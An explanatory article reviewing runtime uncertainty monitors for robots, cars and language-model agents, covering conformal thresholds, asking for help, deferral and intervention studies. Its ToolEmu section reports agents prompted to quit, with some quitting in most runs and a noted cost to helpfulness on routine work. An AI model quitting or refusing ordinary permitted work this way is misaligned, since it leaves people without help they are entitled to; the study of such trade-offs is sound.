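An alarm threshold set in one setting often does not hold in another. In one set of robot-arm tests, thresholds set on familiar tasks raised about twice as many false alarms on new ones. When a confidence threshold was reused on a different set of questions for five language models, all five exceeded their error limit. Conformal prediction can attach a statistical guarantee to a threshold, but the guarantee covers only new cases that resemble those used to set the threshold.

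A developer who moves a monitor to a new setting might reuse the method used to build it, the way its score ranks runs, the numerical threshold, or the guarantee attached to that threshold. Reusing the method is the least risky because the developer calibrates again with new data. The other three can fail separately. Suppose a robot arm's successful runs in a lab score between 0.1 and 0.4, its failures score between 0.5 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.45. If dimmer light in a warehouse adds 0.2 to every score, the ranking is still perfect, but successful runs that would have scored above 0.25 in the lab now set off the alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.65 fixes this. If the dimmer light adds 0.2 only to the scores of successful runs, some of them overlap with the failures and no threshold separates the two. In both cases, the guarantee attached to the original threshold no longer holds.

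### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

For a monitor that should rarely interrupt a successful run, the method works as follows:

1. Collect n successful runs from outside the training data.
2. Record the highest uncertainty score in each run.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
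5. Raise an alarm if the score in a new run goes above it.

With 99 calibration runs and a 10% error target, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list. It sets off the alarm only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a 10% chance. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new run with any old one would not change the probabilities.

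This argument holds even if the score cannot distinguish failures from successes. A monitor that drew a random number for each run would have the same 10% guarantee but catch only about 10% of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which uses the method to set STAC's threshold, therefore claims no guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. It also claims no guarantee against false alarms when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions.

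The 10% is also an average over cases. A monitor could raise false alarms in 2.5% of runs on an easy task and 40% on a hard one, and still average 10% if 80% of the runs were on the easy task. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each task. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so for a particular set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

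Small calibration sets make the threshold unreliable. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and a 5% target, so k is 19 and the threshold is the largest score. With 18 runs, k would exceed the number of scores and the monitor could never raise an alarm. *VLA-FAIL*, with 20 runs and the same target, reports that a single unusual success could raise the threshold so much that the monitor would miss many failures.

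### KnowNo: a robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction can also decide which of several actions remain plausible. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced this use for robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, handles an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" in five steps:

1. The language model writes four candidate next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
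2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and KnowNo reads the probability of each letter. A long description is then at no disadvantage against a short one.
3. KnowNo compares these probabilities with a cutoff from calibration. Each calibration scenario has a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The conformal rule selects one of these scores, q, and the cutoff is 1 − q.
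4. Every option at or above the cutoff goes into the prediction set.
5. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds more, the robot asks a person to choose.

For example, if q is 0.7, the cutoff is 0.3. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both are in the set, so the robot asks. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is in the set, so the robot goes ahead with it. The robot would also go ahead if the 0.85 were on the metal bowl. The guarantee allows such errors but limits how often they happen.

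If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong step only when the right one is missing from the set. Limiting such omissions to 15% therefore gives plans a success rate of at least 85%. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and made the cutoff slightly stricter so that the target would hold for their particular calibration set with 99% probability.

Researchers tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food over several steps, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a chosen level. The researchers tuned that level so that Simple Set matched KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

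| Test | Method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting | No help | – | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | – | 62% | 51% | Never |

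KnowNo met its target for plans in both tests and needed less help than Simple Set. But the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because the guarantee does not cover misidentified objects or failed grasps. It was also far from autonomous, asking for help at least once in 92% of food-sorting trials.

KnowNo also worked with a weaker language model, GPT-3.5. Although GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, it still produced correct plans 87% of the time in a test without the physical robot, but it asked for help more often, in 86% of cases.

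Later work has tried to reduce unnecessary requests for help. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports that its method asked for help with unambiguous instructions much less often than KnowNo at the same target success rate, and that its prediction sets were less likely to include unsafe options. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planner for use with conformal prediction instead of using its existing probabilities. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) extends the approach to missions with formal requirements, such as the order of subtasks. The last two methods still assume that new missions come from the same distribution as the calibration missions.

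### Why sequences strain the assumption

The steps of a run are not exchangeable, because what a robot sees at step 20 depends on what it did at step 19. A threshold calibrated on single steps can also produce many false alarms over a whole run. If each step of a ten-step run had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, about 65% of successful runs would contain at least one.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) set a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs in normal conditions. Warnings were active for only 2.6% of steps, but there were on average 3.3 separate warnings per run. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 runs in normal conditions.

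KnowNo solves this by treating a whole mission as one case. It bases the mission's score on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, and applies the resulting cutoff at every step. Every correct step is in its prediction set exactly when that lowest probability clears the cutoff, so the guarantee covers the whole mission. Scoring each run by its highest uncertainty does the same for an alarm, so that its guarantee covers the whole run.

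Whole runs may not be exchangeable either. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operators' behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons conformal guarantees do not strictly hold for a robot in use.

Intervening after an alarm can also put the system in situations that the calibration runs did not contain, and the guarantee then does not cover the next alarm. For example, a car may be standing in the middle of a junction, or an agent may be continuing a conversation from which the monitor deleted the last messages. A limit on how many successful runs ever trigger an alarm can still hold, because a monitored run is the same as an unmonitored one until the first alarm. KnowNo partly avoids the problem because its calibration missions assume that earlier steps were correct, and a helpful person keeps the robot's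 steps correct.

### From simulated to physical cars

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a one-sixteenth-scale physical car with a simulated copy on a matching track. They trained three types of steering network (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) separately for each world and had each network drive 50 laps. The steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two worlds, but uncertainty, measured as the variance across dropout passes, was higher on the physical car. The increase was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch.

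A threshold set on simulated laps would therefore probably raise more false alarms on the physical track, at least for Epoch. The researchers did not test such an alarm. They asked whether uncertainty in simulation could identify the conditions that would make the physical car fail. To do this, they applied the same distortions, such as blur or artificial fog, to the camera images in simulation and on the physical track.

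In 86 of these tests, the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track, but the physical car left the track in 25 of them. The cutoff was the median uncertainty of the simulated runs. Simulated uncertainty was above it in 21 of the 25 physical failures and in 21 of the 61 successes (34%). The ranking of tests by uncertainty partly carried over to the physical car, even though the scale of the scores changed. This is useful for deciding what to test on a physical car, but a 34% false-alarm rate would be high for a monitor.

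The result may not hold for full-size cars. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) caution that physical tests on small-scale vehicles are not enough to show that results transfer to full-size ones.

### New tasks and conditions for robot arms

*SAFE* reports AUROCs on unseen tasks, which measure whether its ranking transfers. Two later studies also report what happened to false alarms. Both use trained failure predictors instead of entropy, so they test how alarms transfer but not how well raw uncertainty transfers.

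In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks under seven kinds of shift: background, camera position, instruction wording, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting position. Failure rates ranged from 27.5% with a changed layout to 77.5% with a moved camera. Their predictor combines the type of shift with the robot's recent actions and OpenVLA's internal features. They tested it on one task at a time after training it on the other nine.

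After 60 actions, the AUROC on the held-out tasks was 0.85. Predicting failure from the type of shift alone gave 0.67, so part of the 0.85 comes from recognising conditions that are hard for OpenVLA. A fixed threshold of 0.5 on the score at that point flagged 71% of failures and 12.5% of successes. However, 50.7% of successful runs had crossed the threshold at least once by then, so a monitor that stopped the robot at the first crossing would have interrupted half of them.

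False alarms were therefore a bigger problem than ranking, but the study gives no matching figures for familiar tasks, so it does not show how much either got worse. The predictor had also been trained on all seven kinds of shift. VLA-Scope is designed to score a run only if an initial check recognises the conditions as shifted. That check would have left 216 of the 1,400 shifted runs unscored, including 45 in which the robot failed.

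*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* compares how conformal thresholds set on seen tasks for its detector, VLA-TuG, perform on new episodes of those tasks and on unseen tasks. The table averages results over 14 training-and-test splits, and "early" means at or before the moment the failure became apparent.

| False-alarm target | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detections, seen tasks | Early detections, unseen tasks |
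|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 53.4% | 35.3% |
| 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 64.8% | 50.7% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% | 72.9% | 61.8% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 83.1% | 77.3% |

On seen tasks, conformal prediction kept false alarms within the intended rate on average. On unseen tasks, a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 20% allowed 37%, an excess of 17 percentage points, while early detections fell by 11 points.

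The ranking was also worse on unseen tasks. Resetting the threshold with new calibration data could bring false alarms on these tasks back to 20%, but early detections would then be about 42%, judging by the neighbouring rows, compared with 73% on seen tasks.

The researchers propose a stricter procedure, Learn-then-Test, which looks for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm limit and a minimum rate of early detection. If the calibration runs do not provide enough evidence for any threshold, the procedure returns none. With at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection required, it found a threshold in seven of the 14 splits. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in five of those seven and the detection minimum in four.

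The ordinary conformal threshold kept false alarms below 20% on unseen tasks in only three of 14 splits. But the comparison is biased in favour of Learn-then-Test, because that method skipped half of the splits and chose cautious thresholds in the rest. It averaged 15.5% false alarms on unseen tasks and caught only 37% of failures early. Much of its robustness therefore comes from a safety margin, which an operator could also get by setting a lower false-alarm target for the ordinary method.

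A detector can get worse at ranking the steps before a failure above other steps, even when the tasks stay the same. Mahato and Ren trained a detector on runs in which a black rectangle hid part of the camera image, then tested it on runs with a shifted image. Within failed runs, the AUROC for identifying the steps just before failure fell from 0.97 with the rectangle to 0.69 with the shift. Both tests reused the training tasks and starting positions, so performance in a new place could be worse.

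One remedy is to include likely changes in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate the SAFE detector. This raised their measure of ranking from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA in simulation and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST on a real robot. Adding the altered runs only to the calibration data gave 0.68 and 0.66, respectively. They computed these figures from nine threshold settings, so the figures are not comparable with the AUROCs elsewhere. The method depends on the developer anticipating the right changes.

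A robot can adjust its calibration during operation if it can measure what has changed. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, proposes a planner that observes a quantity such as traffic density, generates synthetic data for the current value and calibrates on that data. The planner widens its safety margin to allow for differences between the synthetic data and reality.

### Deferral based on a language model's stated confidence

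A language model's scores can shift even when the tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing the settings a model runs with can alter the distribution of its scores and break the calibration. In the *AlphaDiana* tests, changing the harness reversed the ranking.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence can be used to guarantee a limit on its error rate. The model answers a question if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise defers to a person, and the guarantee covers only the questions it answers. Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

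For each possible threshold, Shen's procedure counts the answers and errors above it on 200 calibration questions. It then computes an upper limit on the true error rate, with a correction for trying many thresholds. The model may answer alone only if this limit is within the allowed error rate for at least one threshold.

Three of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark qualified with a 20% error budget, and none qualified with a 10% budget. Part of the reason is the small calibration set, since even an observed error rate of 8% (16 errors in 200 answers) is compatible with a true rate of about 12%.

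The confidence scores also contributed little to two of the three certificates. Qwen2.5-14B qualified on ARC-Challenge while answering 99.8% of the questions, so it qualified because of its accuracy rather than its deferrals. Deferral made much difference only on TruthfulQA, where the same model answered 43.6% of the questions with an error rate of 14.2%, compared with 21.5% over the whole test.

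Shen then applied thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Rescaling confidence separately for each benchmark cut Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, though the model then answered only 35% of the questions. Llama3.1-8B still exceeded the budget by about 30 points.

For Llama, the error rate worsened far more than the ranking, which was already close to chance. Its AUROC was 0.54 on ARC-Challenge and 0.52 on TruthfulQA, while its accuracy fell from 76% to 51%. A score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones can appear to meet an error limit on easy questions, because most answers there are right anyway.

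## Does acting on an uncertainty alarm improve outcomes?

Acting on an alarm can improve outcomes, but the gain depends as much on the response as on the alarm. In one large experiment, a learned monitor raised language-model agents' scores by 7.8 points on average. In another, a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 made an agent perform much worse.

Acting on alarms improves outcomes only if the alarms come early enough, the failures are still recoverable, and the interventions don't spoil too many runs that would have succeeded. Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail, and a monitor flags 30 of them. If 20 of those alarms come in time and intervening rescues half of those runs, it saves 10. If the monitor also interrupts 12 of the 60 runs that would have succeeded and ruins a third of them, it loses 4. The success rate rises from 60% to only 66%, even though the monitor detects 75% of failures.

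### When an intervention pays

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off with three rates: p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive when p is greater than d / (r + d). In the example above, r is 25% and d is about 6.7%, so intervening helps if more than about 21% of runs would fail without it.

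The researchers trained a small language model on labelled outcomes to predict failure from an agent's steps, so its output is not a raw uncertainty score. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its context. The predictor's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, but on HotpotQA questions the interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. GLM-4.7's success rate was at best unchanged. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the agents nearly always failed, so the interventions had few successful runs to disrupt. The best intervention there raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

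Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates on about 50 tasks before using a monitor. Their pilot for Qwen on ALFWorld correctly predicted a gain from undoing actions but overestimated its size, at 4.7 percentage points compared with 2.1 on the full set of 202 tasks. At a success rate of about 11%, 50 runs include only about five successes for estimating d.

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure would not be enough to choose the best response. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replayed agents' runs up to a chosen point and then compared three responses: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. In ALFWorld situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, where the expert could no longer rescue the run. No threshold on the risk score separated these two groups, even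 after recalibration.

The researchers then trained a controller on the results of the different responses instead of on failure. In a live test on 300 new tasks, this controller handed over to GPT-5.4, the expert, in 35% of runs, and the agents succeeded in 45% of runs. A controller triggered by failure risk handed over in 48% of runs, but the agents succeeded in only 37%.

### What the monitor can do

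The possible responses need different conditions to work, and a false alarm costs something different in each case.

| Response | When it can help | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake a car | There is still room to stop, and stopping is safe | Delay, or a collision from behind |
| Stop a robot arm | The arm and its load are safe when still | An unfinished task |
| Ask a person | Someone is available who knows the answer | That person's time |
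| Defer to a stronger model | The stronger model can still rescue the run | Extra computation |
| Restart or go back | The earlier actions are reversible | A run that might have succeeded |
| Quit | Doing nothing more is safe | An unfinished task |

Little evidence shows whether stopping a robot arm improves outcomes, because most of the robot studies score alarms without carrying out the stop. For language-model agents, restarting a run can be worthwhile even when it doesn't raise the success rate, because it can reduce token use. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), FailFast–RestartSmart cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% by restarting unpromising runs, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

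### Intervening at every step of 1,864 runs

The most thorough test of whether uncertainty can guide an intervention comes from Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*. Two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, attempted tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop, and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. This produced 1,864 runs. The researchers went back to every step of each run except the last, inserted a message into the agent's context and let the agent finish. They did this with four kinds of message:

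- **Reflection:** the agent's own model reviews its progress towards the goal.
- **Critic feedback:** a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and proposes a corrected next action.
- **Stronger-model assistance:** a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chooses the next action.
- **Memory-based guidance:** an advisor compares the run with a list of the agent's typical failures on other tasks and suggests what to do next.

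The resulting "stepwise outcome table" covers about 82,000 continuations. Each entry is the final score with the message minus the score of the original run. The table includes interventions that no alarm would have triggered, including those that damaged successful runs.

The researchers also computed 14 uncertainty scores at every step, including token entropy and the model's own estimate of whether its action was right. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined these scores over a completed run detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

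The same scores were poor at showing where to intervene. The best failure detectors were not the best at finding the steps where a message helped, and for Qwen, better failure detectors tended to be worse at finding those steps (a correlation of −0.41). The model's self-assessment came closest to finding the right step, although it was one of the weakest failure detectors for Gemma and did worse than chance for Qwen. Its ranking of a failed run's steps still had a typical correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of memory-based guidance at those steps.

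Finding the agent's mistake would not solve this problem. In recoverable runs, the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third of the run, but messages helped most in the middle. The best step also depended on the type of message. Within a run, the step rankings for any two message types had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19.

Intervening in successful runs often did harm. On AppWorld, inserting a message at a random step lowered the average score of these runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the type of message. Each run scores 0 or 1, so the most harmful type turned about a third of Qwen's successes into failures.

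### A monitor trained on the benefit of intervening

Li and colleagues used the table to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering":

1. At each step of the training runs, record the 14 uncertainty scores, the step number and the change in final score that a message produced.
2. Fit a model that predicts this change from the uncertainty scores and the step number.
3. Find the highest predicted benefit in each successful training run, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these runs, between 5% and 30%, exceeds it. This share is the "harm budget".
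4. In a new run, insert a message at the first step where the predicted benefit reaches the threshold.

The budget is a target and not a guarantee for new runs.

A second version waits until the agent has finished, then goes back to the step with the highest predicted benefit, if that benefit reaches the threshold. It has more information, but it works only if every action is reversible. Both versions use memory-based guidance, and the table gives their scores out of 100.

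| Tasks | Agent | No intervention | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS improved the score in all 12 comparisons, by 7.8 points on average. Without Qwen on ALFWorld, the average gain is 4.9 points. The version that acts during a run, the only one that counts as a runtime monitor, improved the score by 6.9 points on average.

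Part of the improvement came from giving the agent another try. For this reason, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing interventions at equal numbers of attempts. Li and colleagues ran a similar check by returning the agent to the same step and letting it continue without a message. After they subtracted the effect of this retry, the gain during the run fell from 8.1 to 4.9 points for Gemma on ALFWorld and from 18.6 to 15.7 for Qwen. The 1.1-point gain for Qwen on AppWorld disappeared.

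Limiting interventions also helped. Intervening once in every run, at a step chosen from the training data, lowered Qwen's score on AppWorld by 9.9 points. Raising VoS's own budget to 100% reduced its gain in nine of the 12 comparisons.

VoS also beat the best of five earlier uncertainty triggers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points across all 12. One of the five was the classifier that Barbi and colleagues used to restart games. During a run, however, VoS did between 0.4 points worse and 2.5 points better than the best earlier trigger. A developer would have to decide whether such a small advantage justifies building an outcome table. That requires rerunning the agent from every step, and it has to be repeated for each new agent, type of task and type of message.

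### Deferring to a larger model

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler rule. A small, cheap model proposes each action, and a larger one takes over for that step if the proposal's uncertainty score is too high. The score that worked best was the average surprisal of the action's tokens, which they call perplexity. The table shows results for 400 ALFWorld tasks and the total cost of running the models.

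| Who chooses the actions | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Deferring to GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps matched GPT-5.2's own success rate at about a third of the cost, with about 15% as many calls to it. Most of the gain came simply from using the larger model, since calling it at random steps added 8.7 of the 12.5 points. The other 3.8 points could be due to chance in this one comparison, but Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferring at uncertain steps also beat deferring at random ones with other models and in MiniGrid, a set of navigation puzzles, which makes chance less likely. In MiniGrid, deferral raised Qwen's success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, while GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

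Uncertainty-based deferral cost more than random deferral because it called the larger model later in the run. As a failing ALFWorld run went on, the small model became more uncertain and deferred more often. By then the larger model had a longer history to process and probably less chance of rescuing the run.

The threshold also triggered fewer calls to the larger model, GPT-5.2, than intended. The researchers set it using runs by the small model, Qwen, alone and aimed for five calls per task, but in use Qwen made about 3.6. GPT-5.2's actions changed Qwen's later uncertainty scores. However, random deferral at a fixed rate averaged about 3.7 calls, so most of the shortfall may reflect shorter runs. The researchers suggest recalibrating the threshold with deferral switched on.

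Handing over a single step can achieve much less. When Li and colleagues limited this method to handing over one step per run, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the larger model, Gemma's ALFWorld score rose by only 1.6 points and Qwen's AppWorld score fell by 1.2 points.

### Quitting when the risk is unclear

When an agent is about to do something irreversible, stopping may be better than trying to recover. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested this with 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools and their results. The instructions are harmless but omit important information. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent that stops can explain the problem and ask which address is right.

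Bonagiri and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the agent it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each run's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the instruction to quit raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just telling the agent it could quit raised safety by 0.17 points.

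| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Change in helpfulness | Runs in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

This study did not use a monitor to measure entropy or any other uncertainty score. The agents quit because their prompt included instructions on when to quit, and a model that ignored those instructions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, got no protection from them. Some of the benefit may have come from agents acting more carefully in the runs they finished. GPT-5's average safety score rose by 0.33 points, and its quits would have added at most 0.35 points even if each had raised a run's score from 0 to 3.

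The loss of helpfulness was small on ToolEmu but may be larger in ordinary work. Every ToolEmu task contains a hidden risk, so caution is usually right, and most models' helpfulness was already low. A customer-service agent that quit 72% of clear, routine requests would be of little use.

### Braking and slow reasoning in cars

A car in traffic can't simply quit when uncertainty is high, but it can slow down. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called EnDfuser that generates 128 possible paths from each set of camera and laser readings, one of which the car follows. A safety rule makes the car brake if the variance of the speeds implied by these paths exceeds a threshold.

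On LAV, a set of test routes in the CARLA simulator, the rule raised the driving score by 1.7 points, from 76.4 to 78.1 out of 100. Collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. Scores varied by 4 to 5 points between evaluations, so 27 evaluations of each version are not enough to rule out chance. On Longest6, which has denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often and the driving score fell from 62.6 to 61.9.

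Slowing the car throughout each drive, by the larger of two amounts tested, improved the LAV score about as much as the rule did but caused more timeouts. This suggests that the rule was better targeted than a general slowdown. However, it still seems to have responded mainly to busy traffic. Of the 100 most uncertain moments in one set of Longest6 drives, 83 involved other road users, but only 7 included a collision and 9 more included other unsafe driving.

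SIGMA, the system presented in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is designed to ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect the car's plan. The car drives with a fast onboard planner and can request help from a slower, more capable model in the cloud. If the car is unsure what a roadside object is but would take the same path either way, it doesn't need to request help.

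SIGMA estimates the value of asking by generating several plausible versions of the scene and planning a path through each. If J is the cost of the best path, which reflects factors such as travel time and collision risk, the expected planning gain is

expected gain = average of (J with current uncertainty − J with uncertainty resolved) / J with current uncertainty

The car requests help only if the expected gain justifies the cost and delay, and if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. For example, if the car's cautious path has a penalty of 10 and resolving the uncertainty would lower the average penalty to 7, the expected gain is 30%. The onboard planner keeps control and checks any suggested path.

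On a simulated road with unfamiliar obstacles, SIGMA used two cloud requests and finished in 22.4 seconds on average. A car that sent a request every five seconds used four and took 24.1 seconds, and one that sent none took 25.9. In a test with a moving obstacle, SIGMA overtook a slow vehicle and finished in 17.3 seconds, while the car with regular requests stayed behind the vehicle and took 23.4. With two unfamiliar objects on the road, SIGMA's success rate was more than 6% higher than the next-best method's.

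Chen and colleagues did not compare SIGMA with a car that asks for help whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold. The results show that well-timed requests work better than requests at regular intervals, but not how much the planning calculation improves on a simple uncertainty threshold. The cloud model had also been trained on every object type in the simulator, including those unfamiliar to the car, so its help was probably more reliable than it would be on a real road. SIGMA also depends on the onboard detector to flag unfamiliar objects, and in a separate test the detector flagged only 61% of them.
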